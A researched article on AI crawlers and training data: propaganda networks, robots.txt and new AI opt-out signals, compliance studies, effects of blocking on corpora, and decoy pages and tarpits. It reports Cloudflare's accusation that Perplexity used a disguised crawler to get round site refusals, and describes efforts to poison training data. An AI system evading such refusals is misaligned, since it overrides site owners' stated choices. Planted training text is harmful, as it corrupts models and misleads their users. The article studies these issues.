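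Tests with other propaganda had mixed results. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from a site in Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, load their text with JavaScript, so Common Crawl had archived the pages without the article text. Getting a page crawled therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from it. A model that has memorised an article also won't necessarily present its claims as true.

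There is better evidence for the general claim that propaganda in training data can influence models. A co-author of a 2026 study in *Nature* writes on the solomonmg website that state-controlled media in training data affects how models talk about politics. But the study concerned state media, not a network of little-read copies like the Pravda network.

A benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language tests models without web search. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, it asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives in three languages and scored each answer from 1 to 5. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model judged the answers and may have favoured other Claude models, although disinformation experts checked its judgments. A low score might reflect propaganda in the training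 data, but it might equally mean that the model knows little about the subject or readily accepts a false premise.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a March paper on a model designed to represent languages more equally, describes a filter that removes domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the training data. The paper cites NewsGuard's one-third figure among the reasons for the filter. That figure is a poor guide to what models learn in training, since it came from chatbots that could search the web. The filter is still sensible, because a developer loses little by leaving out machine-translated copies of articles that exist elsewhere.

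## Robots rules for AI crawlers and who obeys them

Pravda's publisher probably wants AI developers to train on its articles, even if some developers filter them out. Many other site owners want AI companies to leave their pages alone, and they usually say so in robots.txt. That file only tells crawlers which pages they may fetch, but these owners care more about what a company does with a page afterwards. Since 2023, AI companies, CDNs and standards groups have tried to extend robots.txt to cover how pages are used as well.

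### From fetching to use

The museum might welcome a crawler that puts its page in a search index but object if the same copy is used to train a model. If a single crawler collects pages for both purposes, one Disallow rule can't allow the first and block the second. The owner also states a preference when the crawler visits, but the decision about training comes later. A workshop report from the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards, notes that the AI developer may be using pages that somebody else collected.

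AI companies first dealt with this by adding names that site owners could block in robots.txt. In 2023, OpenAI and Google both told site owners how to opt out of training this way. The EFF, an American digital rights group, considers scraping the web for training lawful but thought such a signal useful. OpenAI's GPTBot is a separate program that collects training data, so a rule against it controls fetching, like any ordinary robots.txt rule.

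Google-Extended works differently because no crawler uses that name. Googlebot fetches the page, and the Google-Extended entry in robots.txt governs what Google may do with the copy. According to PPC Land, the entry covers training future Gemini models and grounding, which means retrieving pages to support an answer, in Gemini Apps and Google's Vertex AI service. It does not affect whether or where a page appears in Google Search. Site owners have a separate setting for the AI answers in Search, which Google began testing in June 2026 after the British competition regulator imposed a binding requirement. PPC Land also notes that this setting does not affect training.

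A rule about how pages are used is harder to check than a rule about fetching them. If the museum disallows GPTBot, its server logs show whether GPTBot stays away. If it disallows Google-Extended, Googlebot keeps visiting, and the logs look the same whether or not Google trains on the pages. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) describes a similar problem with AI search crawlers. The companies say they don't train on the pages these crawlers collect, but site owners can't verify it.

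The list of crawler names has also grown long. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, the body that sets technical standards for the news industry, tracks 63 of them. Cloudflare (2025) responded by offering to write and update the robots.txt entries for its customers.

### One preference in several notations

Suppose the museum wants to appear in search results but stay out of training data. With separate names, its file has to list each crawler:

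```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
User-agent: Claude-SearchBot
User-agent: PerplexityBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

A new training crawler can fetch everything until the museum hears about it and adds its name.

In September 2025 Cloudflare introduced a shorter form called Content Signals, which also went to the IETF as a proposal the next month. One line states the permitted uses for every visitor:

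```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

A third signal, ai-input, covers putting a page into a model's context to answer a question. Cloudflare adds Content-Signal lines to the robots.txt files it manages, so a line may reflect the company's default rather than the site owner's decision. Those defaults have also varied. For example, Cloudflare's Markdown copies at first permitted training.

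The IETF's AI Preferences working group, known as AIPREF, is developing a similar line with slightly different wording:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n
```

Site owners can easily get the labels and values for AI preferences wrong. Under *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the only valid values are y and n, and software should ignore labels it doesn't know. An owner who writes train-ai=no, or uses Cloudflare's label ai-train, has therefore expressed no preference under that draft. The labels have also changed. The documentation of Nuxt SEO, a toolkit for web developers, still lists a category called ai-output, while the September 2026 draft has ai-use.

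The form that four large AI companies backed in October 2026 keeps the ordinary robots.txt syntax but puts a use where a crawler's name would go:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, lets websites set terms for crawlers as well as allow or block them. A License line in robots.txt points to a separate file of terms, which can include a fee for each crawl or for each AI answer that uses the page.

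The museum's "search yes, training no" still leaves out a large category of use, which includes AI summaries. Keller and Thomson define AI training as using material "to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". Their definition of search excludes summaries and covers only services that link to the original and show excerpts to help people judge its relevance. An answer engine that summarises the museum's page therefore falls under AI use. The museum has stated no preference about AI use, so under the draft, its preference is unknown. It could state one by adding ai-use=n or ai-use=y.

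According to an earlier IETF account, this arrangement is meant to let publishers refuse training, and summaries if they wish, while still appearing in search.

### What Google, Microsoft and the others agreed

The October agreement consists of separate announcements. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each published a post promising to honour the shared signal. The same day, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, who wrote the specification, told the AIPREF mailing list that his company had begun building support for it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) compares the start dates. Microsoft will apply the signal from 1 February 2027, Google plans to do so early in 2027, and OpenAI promised only "the coming months". Anthropic gave no date. Google's list of documentation changes also describes support for the signal as planned rather than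 working.

OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and says the company's existing crawler rules will stay in force. On the same day, OpenAI published *Fair use benefits everyone*, whose title refers to the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI probably sees the opt-out as a courtesy rather than a legal duty, at least in the United States.

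Google and Microsoft made much the same promise about training, and neither will change a site's ordinary search ranking because it opts out. They differ on grounding. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Microsoft announced new preferences that separate grounding from training. *Google and Bing back one robots.txt rule to opt out of AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes three settings: one for training, one for grounding, and one that allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the service it sells to other companies. The museum could refuse training and still let Copilot cite its opening hours.

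If a site refuses training with the shared signal, Google will also stop using it for grounding in Gemini, unless the site's robots.txt explicitly mentions Google-Extended. Kessler (2026) writes in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that a site can stay in Gemini's grounded answers by adding a rule that allows Google-Extended. But Google-Extended also covers training, and Google treats the explicit rule as more specific than the shared signal. The museum may therefore have to either allow both uses in Gemini or refuse both.

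Microsoft has treated two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI controls since 2023, but will stop after 1 March 2027. From 15 December 2026, site owners can record a grounding preference that lasts until the end of September 2027. If publishers that rely on the tags do nothing, their content could become available for training even though they still object.

Under Kelley's draft, blocking every crawler does not count as a training opt-out either, because a rule for all visitors does not apply to the new signal. A site that has disallowed everyone for years has therefore expressed no preference about training. Crawlers that obey the old rule still won't fetch the site's pages, so the distinction matters when a developer gets the pages another way, such as by buying a dataset.

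None of this is an internet standard yet. Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that Kelley's text is an individual draft, which has no formal standing at the IETF. Anyone can submit one, and people submit more than a thousand a year. AIPREF has formally adopted two other drafts, Keller and Thomson's vocabulary and a companion that defines the Content-Usage line. Even the vocabulary carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus. Cooper says the group has mostly agreed on definitions of training and search but still disagrees about AI use.

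Cooper thinks the signal may become the usual one anyway, because the largest search and AI companies support it. Its main advantage over Content-Usage is that many crawlers can already read its syntax. She criticises the companies for leaving out an equivalent for search, since Google and Microsoft run almost the whole web search market and could have given sites a simple way to declare "search yes, training no". The museum's file above only permits fetching in general.

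### Legal weight in the European Union

In the EU, an opt-out can limit what a developer may lawfully copy. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material), unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. IPTC notes that the reservation has to be machine-readable. Research organisations have a separate exception that rights holders can't opt out of.

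The directive does not name a file format. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations, and a voluntary code of practice lets them show that they comply. The code's signatories, who include most of the largest American and European developers, promise to follow robots.txt. They also promise to respect other machine-readable formats that a standards body has adopted, or that are widely used and broadly agreed on at EU level. The new signal uses robots.txt syntax with a meaning the existing standard doesn't define, so it is unclear which of these promises covers it.

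Article 4 also gives the right to the copyright holder, who may not control the website. A photographer whose pictures appear in an online newspaper cannot edit that newspaper's robots.txt. Keller and Thomson acknowledge that a preference in the file shows only that it came from the server, not whose wishes it represents. IPTC therefore also recommends recording the preference inside the image file, so that it can remain in copies of the image.

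Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many wanted to use it once they learned what it does, though most did not trust AI companies to respect it.

### Who blocks whom

News publishers refuse AI crawlers far more often than young software companies do. IPTC examined the robots.txt files of about 500 publishers. On 7 October 2026, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues examined those of 569 companies backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor (*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, 2026). Their employer sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, but they fixed their main counting rules before collecting the full sample.

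| Crawler | Purpose | Publishers that block it | Start-ups that block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Training | 41.3% | 2.3% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | 38.5% | 2.6% |
| GPTBot | Training | 38.1% | 1.9% |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 37.5% | not given |
| OAI-SearchBot | Search | 20.0% | at most 0.5% |
| Claude-SearchBot | Search | 19.3% | at most 0.5% |

A start-up's site is mostly marketing and documentation, which the company wants people and AI systems to find, while a publisher sells the text itself. Both groups block training crawlers more often than search crawlers, so at least some owners use the separate crawler names as intended. But only 15 of the 569 start-ups blocked a training crawler while allowing all three AI search crawlers.

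A robots.txt file can name a crawler without blocking it. GPTBot appears in 98 of the start-ups' files, but only 11 sites block it from any of the six common pages that Mehri and colleagues checked. A survey that counted every file naming GPTBot as blocking it would overstate blocking about ninefold.

About half of the publishers (50.9%) block none of the 63 names, and almost a quarter block more than twenty. Some lists are out of date. Of the 194 publishers that block GPTBot, 14% don't block ClaudeBot, and 34.2% of all the publishers still block anthropic-ai, which Mehri and colleagues class as a legacy name. A shared signal would help with this, but only for the companies that honour it. ByteDance and Common Crawl operate the two crawlers that publishers block most often, and neither was among the four companies that made announcements in October.

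### Which crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues set up their own websites with restrictive robots.txt files and recorded what visiting crawlers did. They studied 24 user-agent names but could judge only eight, because the others either never visited or, like Google-Extended, do not belong to a crawler. Seven obeyed the files: GPTBot, ChatGPT-User, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Amazonbot, Applebot and Meta-ExternalAgent. ByteDance's Bytespider did not. The result for ChatGPT-User may be out of date, since OpenAI no longer says that this crawler follows robots.txt.

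*Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (Kim et al., 2025), a broader study, found less obedience. For 40 days, Kim and colleagues tracked 130 bots that identified themselves by name when visiting the researchers' university websites. They changed the sites' robots.txt in stages, first asking bots to slow down, then restricting them to one part of the site, and finally telling them to stay out. Bots obeyed the stricter rules less often. Compliance also varied by type of bot, and AI search crawlers were among those that rarely checked the file.

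The two studies are compatible. The crawlers that obeyed in the tests by Liu and colleagues belong to large organisations with reputations to protect, while Kim and colleagues observed many kinds of bot, including obscure ones. Bots probably also have more reason to ignore a rule that bars them from a site than one that slows them down, because a slowed bot can still collect the content.

Both studies identify bots largely by the names they declare, so they miss scrapers that claim to be Chrome. A scraper that falsely claims to be GPTBot could also make OpenAI look less compliant with robots rules than it is.

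Commercial figures are harder to interpret. TollBit, which sells a system for charging crawlers, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. Known Agents, which helps site owners write robots.txt rules, says AI bots follow the rules 97.8% of the time. Each company's figure makes its own product more attractive. The figures may also measure different things. If one busy fetcher ignores the rules on thousands of sites, a large share of requests can break the rules even though most bots comply.

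The shared signal will be harder to test than any of these rules. A crawler may fetch a page for search and still respect a refusal of training, so a visit does not show whether the page was used for training. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, notes that publishers would depend on the companies to honour the signal. Outside auditors with access to training records could check, but the announcements do not provide for such audits.

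### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

The best-known dispute over compliance began in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to access sites whose owners had refused it. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay out. When its staff asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers contained details from the sites' pages.

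Cloudflare said Perplexity first tried its declared crawlers and, when a site blocked them, switched to an undeclared crawler that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used changing IP addresses. Cloudflare estimated that the undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawlers. In the same Cloudflare test, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped crawling. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

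Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it millions of requests from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers. It said it used the service only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that an assistant is acting for a user, and is not a crawler, when it opens a page because the user asked about it.

The first argument could greatly reduce Cloudflare's traffic estimate, but it does not explain how Perplexity got text from the test sites. The second, like the case for exempting ChatGPT-User from robots.txt, does little to justify changing the declared name after a site refuses access. By then the site's owner has made a decision about a particular visitor, and the disguise keeps that decision from taking effect. Cloudflare also had a commercial interest in the dispute, since a month earlier it had begun testing a way to charge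 bots.

### Charging for each request

That system, pay per crawl, lets site owners set a price per request instead of only admitting or refusing a crawler. If a crawler asks for a page without agreeing to pay, Cloudflare returns the price with the rarely used HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". The crawler can repeat the request with an offer to pay, or include a maximum price from the start. Cloudflare then delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the owner. Crawlers must sign their requests so that Cloudflare can verify who is paying and one company can't charge its requests to another.

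How much a site can earn depends heavily on its size. At one cent a page, a training crawler that read the museum's 200 pages every month would owe $24 a year. A newspaper with two million articles would earn $20,000 from a single complete crawl, if the crawler's operator was willing to pay that much. A crawler disguised as a browser pays nothing, so charging works only where the CDN can detect it.

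Like the original robots.txt rule, a price per request applies only to fetching a page. An AI company could pay one cent for a page, store it, and use it to train several models or answer thousands of questions. RSL's fee for each answer would match the use better, but the publisher would have to rely on the AI company's own count of those answers.

Few sites have adopted either approach so far. IPTC found RSL licences at only two of the publishers it examined, and few of the refusals Chen and colleagues recorded were requests for payment.

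## What blocking removes from training data

Large sites and news publishers refuse AI crawlers far more often than other sites do, so blocking could change the mixture of text in training data as well as reduce the amount. That could change what models learn.

### How much text has closed

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how blocking affects training corpora. It covered C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public corpora built from Common Crawl's archive. The researchers took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each corpus, plus another 10,000 drawn at random from the domains all three share. They used the Internet Archive to recover the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service for each month from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one AI developer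 or web archive from the whole site.

The share of restricted tokens in the three corpora rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose within a year from under 3% to 20–33%, and among the news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%. The sharp increase began just after OpenAI and Google announced names that site owners could block.

These corpora already contain the blocked text, so the figures show what a new crawl would miss if it obeyed the blocks. No single crawler would miss all of it. Sites with 25.9% of the tokens in C4's largest domains barred OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl's and 9.8% for Google's AI crawler. Terms of service restricted far more, between 45% and 55% of all tokens, but most crawlers ignore them.

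Longpre and colleagues expected robots.txt to restrict another 2% to 4% of tokens by April 2025. A later count on a different corpus roughly fits that forecast. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) found that sites blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 had supplied 8% of FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational English text. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open model by an overlapping group of researchers, gives the same loss for English and about 4% for a multilingual corpus of 47 trillion tokens. The loss can be much greater in data from a few large sites. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found that, among the 50 largest domains in a collection of captioned images, those that barred GPTBot completely supplied 5.4 million of the 11.6 million samples.

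The newest large survey, *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), counts sites instead of tokens. It checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Longpre and colleagues had found full restrictions on 3.4% of their random sample, so ordinary sites may not have changed much since 2024, though the two samples cover different countries and languages. In Lawenda's data, popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, which helps explain how a small share of sites can remove a larger share of the text.

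Many of the Czech and Slovak site owners probably never chose to opt out of AI training. The e-commerce platform Shoptet adds a Content Signals line to its customers' robots.txt files that, by default, allows search but not training. This default accounts for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 70% of the Slovak ones.

Lawenda also found that surveys based on Common Crawl's records miss many sites that opt out. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, 4.30% of the working sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those in Common Crawl's records. Sites that block CCBot rarely get into those records.

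### The gap between reliable and unreliable sites

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades the accuracy of news outlets. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, but only 9.1% of the misinformation sites did. Misinformation sites are also less likely to have the file. Across all working sites, with or without the file, the shares are about 58% and 7%.

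The gap has grown quickly since September 2023, when the shares were 23% and 4.6%. More recent figures for large publishers are higher still. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one training crawler.

Popularity may explain part of the difference, because popular sites block more often and reputable news sites tend to be more popular. But even in the web's top 10,000, ten of the 14 working misinformation sites set no limits on AI crawlers. Motives probably differ too, since a newspaper can lose sales when a model repeats its articles, but a site that exists to spread a claim benefits when a model repeats it.

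The gap between reputable and misinformation sites almost disappears when sites refuse crawlers' requests directly. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused them. Some of those sites might have let in the real ClaudeBot, as many did when Chen and colleagues tested the real Claude.

A simple example shows how unequal blocking changes a collection of news. Suppose a developer has 1,000 news pages, 900 from reputable sites and 100 from misinformation sites, and wants to collect a new set using CCBot. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites and 3.1% of the misinformation sites barred CCBot. If all the sites are the same size, 465 reputable pages and 97 misinformation pages remain. The misinformation share is now:

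97 / (465 + 97) ≈ 17%

It was 10% before. The headline rates of 60.0% and 9.1% would give about 20%, but they count sites that block any AI crawler, and only some of those sites block CCBot.

If the 1,000 news pages are part of a 25,000-page corpus and the other pages stay the same, misinformation makes up 0.4% of the whole corpus both before and after blocking. A model built from the later corpus is trained on no more misinformation than before, but on much less reliable reporting about the same subjects, which might have contradicted the false claims.

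### Why the real mixture differs from the example

Developers can correct the balance by filtering out misinformation pages. Removing 45 of the 97 would bring their share back to 10%. A developer could do this with a list of known sites, much as TildeOpen's developers excluded the Pravda network. But filtering can't replace the 435 missing reputable pages.

Licensing deals mean the shift affects some developers more than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that newspapers such as the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admit OpenAI's crawlers but block other popular AI crawlers. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, which supplied the data for Tobitt's article, found that 75% of the leading news sites blocked Common Crawl's CCBot and 62% blocked OpenAI's GPTBot. A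 university that relies on Common Crawl will therefore probably lose more good journalism than a company that can pay for it.

Old archives also reduce the effect of blocking, because pages that Common Crawl collected before a site barred CCBot can stay in its archive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages from popular domains in FineWeb-Edu and found that more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that now bar CCBot from those pages. A developer who uses the archive still has a newspaper's articles from 2019 but not its latest ones. The reliable part of the corpus therefore gets older on average, while the misinformation stays up to date. Common Crawl has also offered an opt-out registry since 2025 and was still developing it in June 2026, according to its director's *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026).

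Crawlers that ignore robots.txt can still collect a site's pages unless the site or its CDN blocks them. Developers who respect sites' refusals therefore have to do the most work to keep their training data balanced.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for a shift in FineWeb, the larger English corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes. Between the releases for 2020 and 2025, the share of tokens from news outlets rated highly for accuracy fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from "hyperpartisan" domains rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, presumably counting only domains whose political audience was known. The paper gives inconsistent figures for this rise, so the direction is more certain than the size.

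The "hyperpartisan" label depends on whether mostly Democrats or mostly Republicans shared a site's pages on Twitter, not on whether the site is reliable. Word pairs unusually common on the left-leaning sites include "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency, so the hyperpartisan category probably includes some universities and science sites.

Balanced and partisan sites blocked CCBot at similar rates in 2022 and diverged later, which fits the idea that blocking changed the mixture. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking was the cause. Paywalls, newspaper closures or the growth of other sites could have had the same effect. They also tested whether the corpus had become less educational, using the model that was used to select pages for FineWeb-Edu. The share of FineWeb that passed rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. Blocking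 has therefore not caused a general decline by this measure, though the model rates how educational a text seems, and a false text can score well.

### Training models without the blocked sites

Fan and colleagues directly tested how losing the blocked text affects a model. They removed every FineWeb-Edu document from sites that barred at least one crawler on a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not those publishers had opted out, which cut about another 4% of the tokens. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

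| Training text | Average on ten general tests | Questions about *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 42.5% | 28.9% |
| Without sites that opted out | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% | 27.3% |

The general scores are practically the same. The second model's small lead comes entirely from one test of identifying what pronouns refer to. Without that test, it would trail the first by 0.3 points.

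These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because such small models had little knowledge to lose. On a common-sense test with five choices per question, for example, the first two models scored about 20%, no better than guessing. Today's leading models can reproduce many more obscure facts, some of which may appear on only a few sites. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for larger models.

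The experiment also varied the mixture of text but kept the amount fixed. All three models trained on 100 billion tokens, and even the reduced corpus contained many times that number. A developer that already uses nearly all the good text it can find would lose quantity as well, and this experiment can't show how much that matters.

In more specialised tests, however, the model trained without the opted-out sites was worse at handling facts from tables and lists, and at recognising statements that people had altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help with the altered statements. A model with this weakness might also be easier to mislead with false web pages, although the tests did not include any.

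In a separate experiment, the clearest loss was in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that had not opted out, then trained it on another 100 billion, with or without opted-out medical sites. Adding the medical sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding news sites, or mathematics and science sites, instead changed these two scores by at most 1.1 points. The medical sites made little difference in a shorter version of the experiment, so the evidence for this loss comes mainly from one run.

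Training data could lose more medical content if more specialist publishers block AI bots. MediaPost's *Swatting The Bots* reports an ImmuniWeb study in which 74% of top academic journals and 73% of top research databases blocked them. A medical fact that appears in one journal is harder to find elsewhere than a news story that hundreds of sites repeat.

### News and recent events

Removing the news publishers had almost no effect, probably because their reporting also exists elsewhere. Fan and colleagues found that documents sharing a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* article made up 0.354% of the full corpus and still made up 0.267% of the reduced one. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles. The same facts can also appear in Wikipedia or other outlets' reports in different words.

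The *New York Times* questions in the table directly tested what the models had learned from that newspaper. The model trained without the opted-out sites scored 1.4 percentage points lower, or 14 answers out of 1,000, a difference that could easily be chance. It also reproduced the articles' wording slightly less.

These results suggest that models can learn about widely reported events without the original articles. A national election, for example, would still be covered on thousands of other pages. We can infer much less from the results about a story that only one outlet covers. If only the town's newspaper reports that the small museum has lost its funding, and the newspaper blocks training crawlers, a later model may never learn of it.

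The experiment's news questions came from Reuters articles published after October 2021 and from facts that had changed in Wikipedia, so other sites had had time to repeat much of the material. But fewer sites have repeated a story from last week, and an AI system has to search for it.

Many news publishers restrict that route too. BuzzStream found that 49% of leading news sites blocked OAI-SearchBot and 40% blocked ChatGPT-User. If the sites that correct a new rumour block these crawlers and the sites that spread it do not, the result may be a data void like those described in the studies of Pravda.

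News may matter less to users than its share of the training text suggests. Longpre and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of sampled ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 concerned news or current affairs, while news sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens in C4's largest domains. The sample came from a service popular with technical users, and people may ask about news more often now that chatbots search the web.

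### What happened to the publishers

Blocking can also affect the publishers themselves, and so what they produce for later models to learn from. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large newspaper sites, 24 of which eventually blocked AI crawlers. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at sites that blocked with the change at sites that had not yet done so or never did:

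effect = change at blocking sites − change at other sites

For example, if visits to the blocking sites fall by 10% and visits to the others fall by 3%, the estimated effect of blocking is a fall of about 7%. Subtracting the second figure removes influences that affect all newspapers alike, such as a quiet month for news. The estimate is correct only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the blocking. Their trends were similar before the blocking began, which supports that assumption but can't prove it.

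Zhao and Berman's own estimate is also that weekly visits fell by about 7% during the six weeks after blocking. The 95% confidence interval for their main data runs from a fall of about 13% to a fall of less than 1%. Some of the missing visits could have been bots, so the researchers also used a panel that tracks American households' browsing. The panel gave a similar estimate, but with an interval from a 14% fall to a 2% rise. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and the researchers found no loss for smaller publishers.

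The study suggests that blocked publishers may have appeared less often in AI answers, so fewer people remembered to visit them. This is hard to reconcile with the timing. Blocking a training crawler could hardly change a released model within six weeks, and the data end in May 2024, when AI systems still sent publishers very few visitors. If blocking did cause the fall in visits, it probably did so through live retrieval, but the study can't confirm that.

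Publishers now have more ways to opt out of AI training and AI answers separately, and most seem to want the visibility that answers provide. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) looked at 14,871 sites that blocked AI crawlers. A week after Google let sites opt out of its AI Overviews, more than 99.5% of the sites in the study still appeared there.

Zhao and Berman also found that, after ChatGPT's release, large publishers' pages gained 68.1% more interactive elements and 50.1% more advertising and targeting technology, compared with retail sites. The amount of text did not grow faster, and the publishers did not cut back on hiring editorial staff relative to other roles. Zhao and Berman see this as a move towards richer content that language models can't easily copy. But advertising technology hardly counts as richer content, and its growth may reflect a need for revenue. The comparison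 also doesn't show that blocking caused the changes, because it covers publishers in general.

The trend could still affect training data. If a newspaper presents election results only in an interactive map loaded by script, most AI crawlers would miss the results, even if the newspaper allows the crawlers to collect everything.

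## Decoy pages and text planted for training

Most site owners who object to AI crawlers block them or ask them to stay away. A few serve them worthless or misleading pages instead. Some of these owners want to waste the crawlers' time or identify bots. Others hope to damage models trained on the text.

### AI Labyrinth

Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, a decoy service that any customer can turn on, in March 2025. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that blocking a crawler alerts its operator, who then changes methods. The service is meant to avoid alerting the operator. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that ignores a site's rules, it adds hidden links to the pages it sends the crawler. The links lead to decoy pages that a language model wrote in advance, and those link to more decoys.

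The decoys also help Cloudflare detect bots. People can't see the links, and Cloudflare reasons that nobody would go four links deep, so a visitor that does is almost certainly a program. Cloudflare records the visitor's characteristics and uses them to recognise similar bots on other customers' sites.

Cloudflare said it did not want to add to misinformation on the web, so its decoy text is supposed to be true but irrelevant. A crawler looking for a small museum's history might get pages of general science instead. A true page wastes as much of the crawler's time as a false one and makes it just as easy to detect. If a decoy ends up in a training corpus, it should do little harm. But Cloudflare describes checking the pages only for security problems, not for factual accuracy, so they may contain some errors introduced by the model that wrote them.

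*AI Data Poisoning* (2025), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, predicts an arms race in which crawlers get better at hiding and at filtering out decoys, decoys have to become more convincing, and both sides waste energy.

Cloudflare doesn't send verified crawlers to decoy pages, but it might mistake a researcher's unverified agent for a scraper. The agent could then use irrelevant text from those pages in its answer.

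### Tarpits

A tarpit is a program that gives crawlers an endless supply of generated pages that link only to more such pages. The best known is Nepenthes, released in January 2025 by a developer using the name Aaron B. It sends its pages slowly and fills them with text from a Markov chain, which picks each word based on which words tend to follow the previous ones in some sample text. As a result, short phrases sound natural but the page as a whole makes no sense.

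According to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, Aaron B began planning Nepenthes, a program that traps AI scrapers, after Facebook's crawler made more than 30 million requests to his site. He hoped to give robots.txt some "teeth". In 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, he also describes the program as an expression of anger at how the internet is changing. A site owner can use it to hide real pages among thousands of false ones or to waste an AI company's resources, with any damage the nonsense does to a model as a bonus.

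*Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* (2026) makes the more practical complaint that bots from Meta and Anthropic keep sending waves of pointless requests. The site's owner now serves crawlers nonsense from a tiny language model, partly because the owner finds this funny.

Someone who claimed to run an AI company said on Hacker News that tarpits are easy to avoid. Aaron B replied that his logs held millions of visits, including some from Google. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar program called Iocaine. The researchers' crawler finished an ordinary site after 395 requests. In the tarpit, it found more than four new addresses per request and still had 5,053 left to visit when they stopped it at 1,500 requests. A crawler therefore leaves a tarpit only if its operator has set a limit, such as a maximum number of pages per site,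 which is easy to do.

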